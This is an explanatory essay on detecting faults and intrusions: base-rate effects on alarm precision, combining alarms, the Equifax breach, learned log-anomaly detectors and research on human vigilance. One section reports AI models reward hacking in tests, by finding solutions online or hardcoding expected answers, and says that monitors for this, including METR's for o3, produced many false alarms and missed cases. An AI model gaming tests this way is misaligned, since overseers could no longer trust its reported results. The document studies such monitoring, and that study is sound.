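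Some cases are hard to put in either group. "Drop table" is a database command that deletes a table, and attackers try to insert it into websites. One security provider's customer sold a piece of furniture by that name, apparently a folding side table, and every sale set off the alarm. The rule correctly matched the words, but there was no attack. The provider couldn't turn the rule off because a real attack would use the same words.

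In Yang and colleagues' data, at least 76% of the alarms were correct in the sense that they reported an attempt or a harmless event that matched a rule. But an analyst who wants to know whether someone has broken in still has to sort through all of these alarms, and the harmless events take time to explain. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, which made attempts on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system.

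The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy. An engineer can correct a badly written rule, but recognizing that a correct alarm is about a harmless event requires knowledge of the organization. Yang and colleagues needed two of the centre's analysts to go through each category of alarm and explain what was normal there. Outside security firms set off about 2.7 million alarms while testing or auditing the network with the centre's agreement. A list of the firms' addresses would have been enough to remove these alarms, which better detection would not have done.

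### Counting incidents instead of records

Axelsson counted single records, although an officer cares about intrusions. Counting differently can change the result, but it depends on how one does it.

In the first version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) also did the calculation for groups of ten records, which he called events. This gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 events produces 100 false alarms and two true ones, so the precision is still 2%. The officer has a tenth as many alarms to check, which is an improvement, but the proportion of false alarms is the same because the base rate hasn't changed.

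Larger units raise the base rate. If the unit is everything one user does in a day and the installation has 24 users, two intrusions through different accounts give a base rate of 1 in 12. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 user-days, nearly every alarm would be real.

However, that false alarm rate is much harder to achieve for a user's whole day than for one record. Each user produces almost 42,000 records a day on average. A detector that wrongly flags one record in 1,000 would raise about 42 false alarms per user a day, so every user would look suspicious every day. Using whole days instead of single records helps only if the detector judges the day's activity as a whole. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue" of how much data a detector should examine before deciding.

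Grouping has another advantage that his calculation leaves out. An intrusion that affects ten records gives the detector ten chances to catch it. If the detector flags each of these records with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, it will flag at least one in 97% of such intrusions. Engineers can therefore make the detector require stronger evidence before it flags a record, without missing many intrusions. In practice the ten records have a common cause, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the rest, and the gain is smaller.

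### Waiting for more evidence

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait after a signal before acting on it. The paper starts from the same difficulty as Axelsson, which is that hackers are so rare that a user flagged by even a good detector may be more likely innocent than guilty. Acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Waiting gives the user time to trigger more signals or carry on normally.

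The paper derives the best waiting time mathematically, but the result is hard to use in many situations, so the paper also derives a simpler, short-sighted policy. In simulations, this policy outperformed several that organizations often use, including "m-strike" policies, under which they act after a fixed number of signals.

A second signal can make alarms much more reliable. In Axelsson's example, a detector flags 70% of intrusive records and 1 in 1,000 normal ones, and only 1.4% of the records it flags are intrusive. By Bayes' theorem, each alarm multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 700. If a second detector is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, 91% of the records that both flag are intrusive.

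Combining alarms to screen out false ones assumes that their mistakes are unrelated, which may not be true. If a harmless backup program sets off the same rule every night, the second alarm adds almost no evidence of a fault. Detectors in series have the same problem if they are all likely to misread the same harmless event.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) used eight datasets to test several ways of combining alarms. They scored each alarm by its severity and by the alarms around it. The best single clue was how many different rules had fired for the same machine or network address within an hour. It did better than counting alarms, presumably because a harmless cause is less likely to set off many different rules.

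In the hardest case, only 44 of 9,186 alarms were real, or 1 in 209. Sorting by all the clues combined placed 43 of the 44 in the top tenth of the list, compared with about 29 when sorting by severity alone. An analyst who read only the top tenth would save 90% of the work and miss one real alarm, but about 95% of the alarms they read would still be false. Seven of the eight datasets also came from test networks with simulated users, who behave more repetitively than real people.

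Yang and colleagues found that unusual combinations of alarms stood out in the three attacks they could check, while Uetz and colleagues found that rare types of alarm ranked no better than chance. These findings may not conflict, because Yang and colleagues added up a rarity score for every different type of alarm on a machine, so their measure also rose with the variety of alarms. In some of Uetz and colleagues' data, most of the alarms came from the attack, so the rare ones were harmless.

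Waiting for later alarms also delays the response. The method that worked best for Uetz and colleagues scored each alarm using those before and after it, so with a one-hour window it had to wait about half an hour. It ranked a real alarm above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 75% when it could use only earlier alarms. A half-hour delay may be acceptable when an intruder is slowly exploring a network. At Knight Capital, which lost about $10 million a minute, it would have cost about $300 million.

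### When faults are common

The argument weakens as the base rate rises. If one case in ten is faulty, a detector that catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 1% of sound cases will be right in 89% of its alarms. Axelsson thought that a computer installation where 30% of the activity was intrusive would have a serious problem, but some AI agents misbehave more often than that in tests.

Reward hacking occurs when an AI model gets a good score without doing the task properly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models that searched online for existing solutions or wrote the expected answers directly into a program. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares how often models do such things across 25 test scenarios. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*,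 the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Imagine a monitor that flags 90% of the runs in which a model cheats and 5% of the honest ones. Those two figures are invented, but the cheating rates are Gray Swan's:

| Model | Runs with cheating, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 7 | 50 | 13% | 1 |
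| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41 | 37 | 48 | 43% | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 509 | 458 | 25 | 95% | 51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 628 | 565 | 19 | 97% | 63 |

The same monitor would be a nuisance with the best-behaved model, but its alarms would be very reliable with the worst. With the worst model, false alarms are hardly a problem and the detection rate matters more, because the monitor misses 63 cases in every 1,000 runs. The supervisor also needs the monitor less, because a random sample of 20 runs would almost certainly include at least one in which Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated. A sample of the same size would have about a 15% chance of catching GPT-6.2 Astra.

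These rates come from test scenarios and don't estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary use. They also vary between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports a rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety. In ordinary work, the base rate depends on how often a task gives the model an opportunity to cheat. Gray Swan argues, in a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that agents get such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate leads to frequent dishonesty. If a model cheated in only one run in 10,000, though, the imaginary monitor would raise more than 500 false alarms for every true one.

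Real monitors have had trouble even in tests where cheating was not especially rare. When the research organization METR looked for reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3, it picked out runs with unusually high scores on some tasks and had another model look for suspicious behaviour on others. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that both methods had a very high false-positive rate. In three groups of tasks where high scores had revealed cheating, METR examined every run and found many more examples, which the score search had missed because failed attempts to cheat did not produce high scores.

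Supervisors can sometimes raise the base rate by choosing when to look. Suppose a system develops a fault on 1 in 1,000 ordinary days but on 1 in 20 days when it runs new software. If the false alarm rate stays the same, the odds that a given alarm is real are about 50 times as high on days with new software. Knight's 97 e-mails arrived on the first morning of a new trading program, when an unfamiliar error message deserved more attention than usual.

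A high base rate for one kind of fault doesn't make a rarer kind easier to find. If a model takes shortcuts in half of its runs, alarms about shortcuts will mostly be right. But if a supervisor is looking for the one run in 100,000 where a shortcut deletes a customer's data, an alarm that fires for every shortcut will flag about 50,000 runs for each deletion.

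## Anomaly, fault and wrong decision

An alarm can correctly flag an unusual record and still leave the supervisor unsure whether anything is wrong. An anomaly is a record or pattern that is unusual by some model of normal operation. It is not necessarily a fault, because the system may be doing what its makers intended. A system makes a wrong decision, in the narrow sense, when it works as specified but decides something it should not have.

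Researchers often merge anomalies and faults. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, defines log anomaly detection as finding "unexpected or undesired" behaviour, although a great deal of behaviour is one and not the other. An imaginary lender whose software approves and refuses loans could have any of the three problems alone:

- The morning after a television advert, applications triple. The log looks like nothing before it, but the software handles every application correctly.
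- The software is supposed to send every refused applicant a letter with the reasons. Since its launch it has never sent one to people who applied by phone. The decisions are right, and each day's log looks like the last.
- The lender requires twelve months of unbroken earnings. The software therefore refuses a nurse who has just returned from maternity leave to a job she has held for nine years. It refuses several such people a week, exactly as the lender specified.

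Software can find an anomaly just by comparing new records with old ones. Finding a fault also requires a specification of what the system is meant to do. Recognizing a wrong decision requires a standard from outside the system, such as the law, the lender's own interests or what happens to the applicant later. Changing the specification can turn a wrong decision into a fault. If the lender's specification had exempted parental leave, refusing the nurse would have been a fault that a simple program could have searched for.

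Evidence about wrong decisions is also lopsided. The lender eventually finds out from missed payments that it approved someone who can't pay, but it never finds out that it refused someone who would have repaid.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because it works faster and takes more into account than they can. They can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear which decisions a person should accept, so Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. That goes too far for the lender, because a loan officer who could never recompute a credit score can still see that maternity leave is a bad reason to refuse a nurse a loan.

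### A controller that hides a failure

Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, in Bainbridge's word, because the controller counteracts the changes that would reveal it. By the time a trend is visible, it may be out of control.

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at two metres by adjusting an inlet valve, which is normally 40% open. The tank starts to leak, and as the leak grows, the controller opens the valve by another five percentage points each day. After 12 days the valve is fully open, and the level starts to fall because the controller can no longer compensate for the leak. A supervisor watching the level sees a steady two metres until then, and learns of the leak only when the level falls.

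Software that retries failed requests can hide a failure in the same way. If a service makes up to four attempts at each request and 1% of attempts fail independently, all four fail only once in 100 million requests. If 47% of attempts fail, all four fail in 4.9% of requests, so an alarm that goes off when fewer than 95% of requests succeed would still be silent. Real failures tend to cluster, which would set off the alarm at a lower rate of failed attempts.

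Both failures are obvious to someone who checks how hard the system is working, by looking at the valve's position in one case and the number of retries in the other. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems watch for such unusual movements, and that they "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse. A controller can keep the tank's level steady, which is its job, while raising an alarm about the valve. Somebody still has to decide how far open is too far, because a valve at 60% may only mean that the plant is using more water than usual.

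### The uninspected traffic at Equifax

A fault can also stop records from being written. Equifax, one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies, had a device that inspected its network traffic for signs of an attack. To inspect encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic token used for identification. The certificate expired and nobody replaced it, so the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected.

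*Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes what followed. On May 13, 2017, attackers began exploiting a known weakness in Equifax's website for disputing credit reports. They found unencrypted usernames and passwords and used them to get from the website's three databases into 48 others. They ran about 9,000 queries and took the data out in small amounts over encrypted connections. After 76 days, an administrator doing routine checks replaced the certificate. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognized signs of an intrusion.

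GAO, which relied largely on information from Equifax and its consultant, put the number of people affected at at least 145.5 million. The House Oversight Committee's *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), written by the committee's majority staff, gives 148 million. GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach, while the House report, as quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*, says it expired 19 months before the breach was discovered. By either account, the device had been silent for so long that a program comparing each day with the previous months would have found nothing unusual.

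A tool for reporting attacks produces no alarms when there are no attacks, but also none when it is broken. The more often it normally raises alarms, the more likely it is that a given period without any means it has failed. If it raises five alarms a day on average, at random times, a day with none should happen about once in 150 days, so a week with none is good evidence of a failure. If it averages one a month, more than a third of months will have none anyway. The usual remedy is to make the tool report regularly that it is working, for example by logging how many encrypted connections it inspected in the past hour, and to raise an alarm if that report is missing or the number is zero.

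Equifax would not have needed even that, because a certificate contains its own expiry date. But a reminder might not have got much attention. According to CyberScoop, House investigators found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring "business-critical" domains.

The device could also have blocked the traffic it couldn't inspect. The failure would then have been obvious, because customers would have found the website broken, and Equifax would probably have replaced the certificate within a day. But many companies would rather let traffic through uninspected for a while than shut down a service over an expired certificate.

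The servers' own logs did record the attackers' commands, and Equifax later used those logs to reconstruct the attack. The attackers' activity blended in with regular traffic, but GAO also notes that their 9,000 queries were many more than normal operations would need, and that Equifax had not limited how often anyone could query the databases. The queries averaged nearly 120 a day, so a limit might have exposed an attack that was hard to recognize from any one query.

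### A gap that no single file shows

Unfair treatment can also be invisible in any one record. Suppose the lender approves 50% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, and the groups are equally creditworthy. The software refuses 348 of 600 applicants from the second group. At the first group's rate it would have refused 300, so 48 of the refusals are due to the gap, but the records don't show which ones. Each file contains a score below the cut-off and a plausible reason, so a supervisor could read all 348 and find every refusal defensible.

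The gap becomes visible only when someone counts, and small counts vary by chance. Statisticians usually plan for 5% significance, meaning that equal treatment would produce a gap big enough to count as a finding only 5% of the time, and for 80% power, meaning that the test will detect the real gap in 80% of samples. The number of decisions that this requires, n per group, follows from the gap's standard error, which measures how much it varies between samples:

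- standard error = √((0.50 × 0.50 + 0.42 × 0.58) ÷ n) = √(0.4936 ÷ n)
- for 5% significance, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors
- for 80% power, the real gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total
- 0.08 = 2.80 × √(0.4936 ÷ n), so n = 0.4936 × (2.80 ÷ 0.08)² ≈ 605

The lender therefore needs about 600 decisions from each group. With 100 from each, it would detect the gap about one time in five. If the gap were four points instead of eight, the lender would need about 2,400 from each group. If the gap is eight points but the second group makes up a tenth of all applicants, it needs about 330 decisions from that group and 3,000 from the other. The log may not record the applicants' groups, and then nobody can do the calculation.

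A gap in approval rates between two groups does not prove unfairness, because the groups may differ in income or debt. A lender can compare only applicants with similar finances, but each comparison then has fewer cases, so the lender needs more decisions overall. Equal approval rates don't prove fairness either, since one group might be better qualified. A lender who tests 20 groups at 5% significance should also expect about one false alarm.

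One way to get evidence from a single file is to change the applicant's group and run the application again. If the decision changes, the software is using the group directly. If the software relies instead on something correlated with the group, such as the applicant's postcode, the rerun will give the same decision and the gap between groups will remain.

### Rules, thresholds and learned models

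Detection software has to define "unusual" in some way, and the definition determines which faults it can find.

A rule raises an alarm when records match a condition that someone wrote in advance, such as five failed logins within a minute. It reliably finds the faults its author had in mind, but an attacker who tries four passwords a minute doesn't set it off.

Software with a threshold alarm compares a number with a fixed limit or with that number's recent values. Suppose a company averages 100 failed logins a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and an alarm goes off above 130. An attacker who makes ten wrong guesses a day will rarely set it off, and that adds up to 3,650 guesses in a year. If the software keeps updating its average, the attacker's guesses raise the level it treats as normal.

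Learned models derive their definition of normal from past logs. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (Le and Zhang, 2022) describes the common procedure. Software first replaces the variable parts of each message with a placeholder, so that thousands of messages about different blocks of data become one template, "Verification succeeded for *". It then groups the templates by task or time and converts each group into numbers for a neural network. DeepLog, a well-known detector, trains on normal logs to predict the next template and flags events that don't fit its predictions. It can therefore catch events in the wrong order without a hand-written rule.

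Removing the variable parts also removes evidence. *LogNEO* (2026), which presents a detector of this type, reports on 50 faults its detector missed and 50 false alarms, in logs from HDFS, a distributed file system. About 70% of the missed faults were disk failures that appeared as abnormal numbers inside ordinary messages, and the detector never received those numbers. In 62% of the false alarms, the system had done something rare but legitimate, such as recovering data in an emergency.

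Other learned models train on examples that people have labelled as normal or faulty. They are good at recognizing further cases of the same faults, but their training gives them little basis for detecting new kinds.

Language models can use their general knowledge of computers to detect anomalies. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) compared one with older tools on 75 login scenarios they staged on a test network. Wazuh, which works mainly with rules, missed 69% of the anomalous scenarios, and OpenSearch's statistical detector missed 75%. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, missed 12%. Of 20 borderline cases, Llama caught 16, Wazuh four and OpenSearch three.

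The comparison favours the language model, which received a prepared description of each scenario and a list of behavioural cues to consider. The test also included few normal scenarios. The published rates imply that there were 24, alongside 51 anomalous ones, and that the model wrongly flagged two of the 24. If it flagged normal logins at that rate in a company where one login in 10,000 was malicious, only about one alarm in 950 would be real, though 24 scenarios are far too few to estimate the rate well.

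| Method | What counts as unusual | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A match with a condition that someone wrote | Known faults, and the absence of a record that someone knew to expect | Faults that nobody foresaw |
| Threshold | A number beyond a limit or far from its recent average | Sudden changes in volume, speed or errors | Slow changes, and faults that leave the number alone |
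| Model of normal logs | Events that were unlikely in the training logs | New events and events in the wrong order | Faults that were already there during training, and wrong values in ordinary messages |
| Model trained on labelled faults | Similarity to earlier faults | Repeats and close variants | New kinds of fault |
| Language model | A conflict with its instructions or its general knowledge | Faults that a knowledgeable outsider would recognize | Faults that only local knowledge reveals |

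None of these methods would flag the nurse's refusal unless someone had first decided that such refusals were wrong. A model of normal logs would learn to classify them as normal.

### From an anomaly to a meaningful report

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, two network security researchers, asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why security teams hardly used machine learning to find intrusions, although it worked well for tasks such as recommending products and filtering spam. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Mistakes are also more serious in security. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Normal network traffic also varies so much that harmless oddities are common.

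Sommer and Paxson called a further problem the "semantic gap". A detector reports that some activity differs from normal, but the operator wants to know what it means. Whether the activity is an attack, a misconfiguration or a new but legitimate program depends partly on local policy. File-sharing traffic that is acceptable at a university may be forbidden at a bank, though it looks the same at both. In their view, many researchers stopped after showing that their system could find deviations. Sommer and Paxson advised starting with a narrow, well-understood kind of attack and working out why a detector gets its results, right or wrong.

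Their argument is strongest against detectors that output only a score. A language model can at least suggest an explanation, and Zou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Context-aware Anomaly Detection*, measured how often that explanation is right. They built 1,252 short cases from cloud computing, each with metrics and a log. Some cases contained a real problem, such as a memory leak or ransomware. In the others, the metrics looked alarming but the log contained a harmless explanation, such as a nightly backup.

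When the researchers gave the data directly to six language models, the models caught 87% of the anomalous cases on average but also flagged 63% of the normal ones. The researchers then divided the work between several language-model agents and added a program that checked each proposed explanation against the metrics and log messages it should produce. This system caught 93% of the anomalous cases and flagged 13% of the normal ones. It named the right scenario in 76% of cases, so it was still better at detecting anomalies than explaining them. Three of the models named the right scenario 97% to 100% of the time when choosing from only five, but 75% to 79% with the full list.

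That is an improvement on what Sommer and Paxson saw, but the checking program had a rule for each anomalous scenario on the list and would have had none to confirm the explanation of an unlisted fault. A language model generated much of the data, which may be tidier than real logs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

Specific background information also helps. *Log Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models via Knowledge-Enriched Fusion* (2025) found that small models labelled nearly every event anomalous and that larger ones still misclassified many normal events. Giving the models relevant reference entries from the logs improved the results considerably, but a general summary of the logs hardly helped.

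### How learned detectors do on later logs

Before Le and Zhang's study, many papers had reported near-perfect detection on a few public logs. They usually measured it by F1, which combines precision with the detection rate and is 1 for a perfect detector. Le and Zhang showed that much of this success came from how researchers had split the data. If researchers shuffle a log before dividing it into training and test sets, the detector trains on records from the same periods as the test records. In real use, it could train only on past records.

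On BGL, a log from a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, DeepLog's F1 score was 0.927 when the data was shuffled before being split, but 0.426 when it was split in time order. With the time-ordered split, DeepLog still detected 99% of the faulty stretches, but it also flagged 56% of the normal ones because it treated every new type of message as an anomaly.

The problem has persisted in some newer tests. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, tested six detectors on BGL. The detectors' F1 scores were between 0.87 and 0.99 when the data was shuffled and between 0.27 and 0.49 when it was in time order. Of the log's 2,746 message templates, 1,222 first appeared during the test period. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) also found that new kinds of normal message kept appearing in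 such logs, however much of the data was used for training.

HDFS, the other popular benchmark, is very repetitive. Xiao and colleagues counted only 589 different patterns of events in 575,061 sessions, and with shuffled data 99.95% of the test sessions matched a pattern from training. When they kept patterns from appearing in both the training and test sets, every detector's average F1 fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.32 and 0.93. Logistic regression, the simplest method they tried, performed best.

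Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection*, got much better results with language models, even though they also kept the logs in time order. Their best models, further trained on labelled logs, averaged an F1 of about 0.99 over three public datasets. Models given only a written prompt averaged between 0.58 and 0.61.

| Detector, tested on BGL | F1, shuffled | F1, in time order |
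|---|---|---|
| DeepLog (Le and Zhang) | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| LogRobust, trained on labelled faults (Le and Zhang) | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Classifier using event counts (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Classifier using the words in messages (Xiao and colleagues) | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Language model with a plain prompt (Li and colleagues) | not tested | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained further on labelled logs (Li and colleagues) | not tested | 1.00 |

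The results of tests run in time order conflict, and the studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why. The choice of test period matters a lot. One of Xiao and colleagues' detectors scored 0.90 out of 1 for ranking faulty stretches above normal ones in one part of BGL, but 0.33 in a later part. Language models also have an advantage with new messages because they already know most of the words. Of the 1,222 new templates, 418 contained no word that Xiao and colleagues' word-based classifier had learned. But BGL has been public for almost two decades, so it may also have been in the language models' original training data. A company with a different system can't conclude much from either a high score such as 0.99 or a low one such as 0.40.

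There is less evidence from working systems. *DeepParse* (2026) tested a learned detector on authentication logs from production systems. Better template extraction raised the detector's F1 from 0.91 to 0.95, but the detector still produced 96 false alarms a day, down from 147. People could easily recognize the anomalies in these logs, so the detector might do worse on subtler ones. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a detector for electricity production that ranks deviations in a daily report. Experts found the report much easier to work with than the large number of alarms they had received before. Most of the remaining false alarms came from situations that were unlike those in the training data but were not faults.

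### Which faults someone can specify in advance

Some faults can be detected by checking a date or a number. An engineer can write a rule for a certificate that is about to expire, a monitoring tool that has stopped reporting, a valve that is open too far or an approval gap above a certain size. These rules are easy to write and run, and they don't need a model of what is normal. If such a fault goes unnoticed, it is usually because nobody wrote the rule or nobody acted on the alarm.

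For many other faults, nobody can predict the cause, but someone can still state a condition that the fault would break. Knight Capital's router, for example, was never supposed to trade more shares than the customer ordered. Checking such a condition works best for systems with a precise purpose and easily measured results. A rule like "treat applicants fairly" is hard to check automatically until someone chooses a measure of fairness, and people reasonably disagree about which one to use.

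Checking records against even a good specification does not reveal misuse that stays within the rules, such as an intruder's careful use of a stolen password. A specification can also be mistaken, as in the nurse's case, where checking the software against it would only confirm that the software was working as specified.

Supervisors have to look for these problems outside the log, in complaints, appeals and later results. Sometimes they have to create the evidence. The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans and wait months or years for the answer, but without such a test it has no direct way to find out how many of its refusals are mistakes.

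## Attention during long normal periods

A loan officer who reviews refusals all day may pass over one they would have questioned if a colleague had shown it to them on its own. People miss things they can recognize, and they miss more when nearly everything they look at is normal. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly with people watching dials, flashing lights and X-ray images.

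### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor can miss a fault because it looks like a normal record, or because it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to report. Signal detection theory measures these two causes separately.

In a simple model, a supervisor gives each record a mental score for how suspicious it looks. Normal records score 0 on average and faulty ones score 2. Within each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some normal records look more suspicious than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which is 2 here. The supervisor reports any record that scores above a threshold called the criterion.

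- With a neutral criterion of 1, halfway between the averages, the supervisor reports 84% of faulty records and 16% of normal ones.
- With a stricter criterion of 2, the supervisor reports 50% of faulty records and 2% of normal ones.

The share of missed faults rises from 16% to 50%, although the supervisor is as good as before at telling faulty records from normal ones. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) points out that a researcher who knows only the detection rate can't tell a stricter criterion from a loss of ability. The researcher also needs the false alarm rate, but in many experiments people make too few false alarms to measure it well.

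A strict criterion can be quite reasonable. Suppose the supervisor reads 10,000 records, of which 100 are faulty:

| Criterion | Missed faults | False alarms | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,571 | 1,587 |
| 2 | 50 | 225 | 275 |
| 3.3 | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Report nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The criterion that produces the fewest mistakes is d′ ÷ 2 + ln(normal records ÷ faulty records) ÷ d′, which is about 3.3 when d′ is 2 and there are 99 normal records for every faulty one. So a supervisor who tries to make as few mistakes as possible will miss 90% of the faults. The neutral criterion is best only if missing a fault is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That may well be true of a fault like Knight's, but someone who spends all day dismissing false alarms feels that burden much more directly than the harm from a missed fault.

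### Mackworth's clock

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps, and had to report its rare double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that people detected clearly fewer of these signals after the first half hour, and that the same happened with sounds. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging them to pay attention had no effect. Bainbridge relied on this half-hour limit when she argued that people can't keep monitoring a display on which little happens.

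How much detection declines, and how soon, depends on the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, a paper on air traffic controllers, cites a 15% fall in detection within 30 minutes of monotonous work. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a field study of airport screeners whose detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. Klein and Feltmate review an experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

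Researchers have argued for 60 years about whether people become worse at recognizing signals during a long watch or stricter about reporting them. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became stricter, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they became less sensitive to signals. Raja Parasuraman later offered a way to reconcile such results. In his experiment with sounds, people reported less over time in every condition, but their sensitivity fell only when the sounds came quickly and each had to be compared with a remembered standard. Someone watching log records scroll past works under much the same conditions. In 1995, however, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many that didn't fit Parasuraman's description.

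Thomson and colleagues objected that some of this loss of sensitivity is an artefact of having too few false alarms. Suppose that a person's sensitivity stays at 3 while their criterion rises from 2.5 to 3. Their detection rate falls from 69% to 50%, and their false alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. In a test with 100 normal cases, the researcher will probably see no false alarms at either stage. Researchers commonly count zero as half a false alarm, which here gives a rate of 0.5% at both stages, so the calculated sensitivity falls from 3.1 to 2.6 even though the real sensitivity hasn't changed.

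Thomson's team had people watch a stream of words and respond to names of four-legged animals. For one group, they added names of other animals, which were easy to confuse with the targets and so produced more false alarms. When the team compared responses to the targets with responses to these similar words, people's criterion for responding still became stricter over the session, but their sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored large parts of the literature. Researchers using a newer method, which compares responses to weak and strong signals early and late in a session, found a stricter criterion, some loss of sensitivity and more lapses, in which people fail to respond at all. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing dataset, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some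 reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts but that it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

The remedy for an unreported fault depends on why it went unreported. A break may help a supervisor whose attention has lapsed, but it won't help one who notices a suspicious record and doesn't think reporting it is worth the trouble.

### Is the decline a product of the laboratory?

Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that vigilance declines partly because of how monitoring tasks are set up. In his view, people who have to stare at a dull display that somebody else designed may stop caring about it without becoming any less able to keep watch in general.

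Klein and Feltmate accept that much of the research has been unrealistic, and they illustrate why with an old dispute. Don Norman, a cognitive psychologist, suggested changing vigilance experiments so that people would make more false alarms, because the theory needed them. Harry Jerison, who studied vigilance, thought this might remove what made the task a good model of keeping watch.

Some of the evidence comes from workplaces. In the 1970s, John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 applications of the theory to vigilance. Around half were industrial, and the consistent finding was that people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter over time. The airport screeners were also doing their ordinary job. Even jumping spiders, which aren't following an experimenter's instructions, respond less and less during a long task.

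Hancock's objection still matters in practice, because if the design of the task causes part of the decline, a better design could prevent that part. A company that assigns someone to watch records scroll down a screen is giving them much the same task as Mackworth gave his subjects.

### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity makes people miss a larger share of targets, even when they can look for as long as they like. This is called the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched images somewhat like those at airport checkpoints. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

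Many of these misses may be slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had 20 people look for tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and other objects. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer:

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
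| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who were used to answering "no tool" sometimes saw the tool just as they pressed the wrong key. The second group missed 27% of the rarest tools before corrections, but caught well over half of these mistakes themselves.

But the tools were easy to recognize, and false alarm rates stayed below 1%. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, the prevalence effect persisted even when people could correct their last answer. Slips seem to explain many misses in fast, easy searches but fewer in difficult ones.

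Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell targets from non-targets) showed no reliable change. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

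The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people in some sorting tasks shift the other way and start counting milder cases as targets when real ones become scarce. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies overstate the effect for jobs with little feedback. Supervisors of automated systems often get little feedback, since nobody tells them about a fault that everyone missed.

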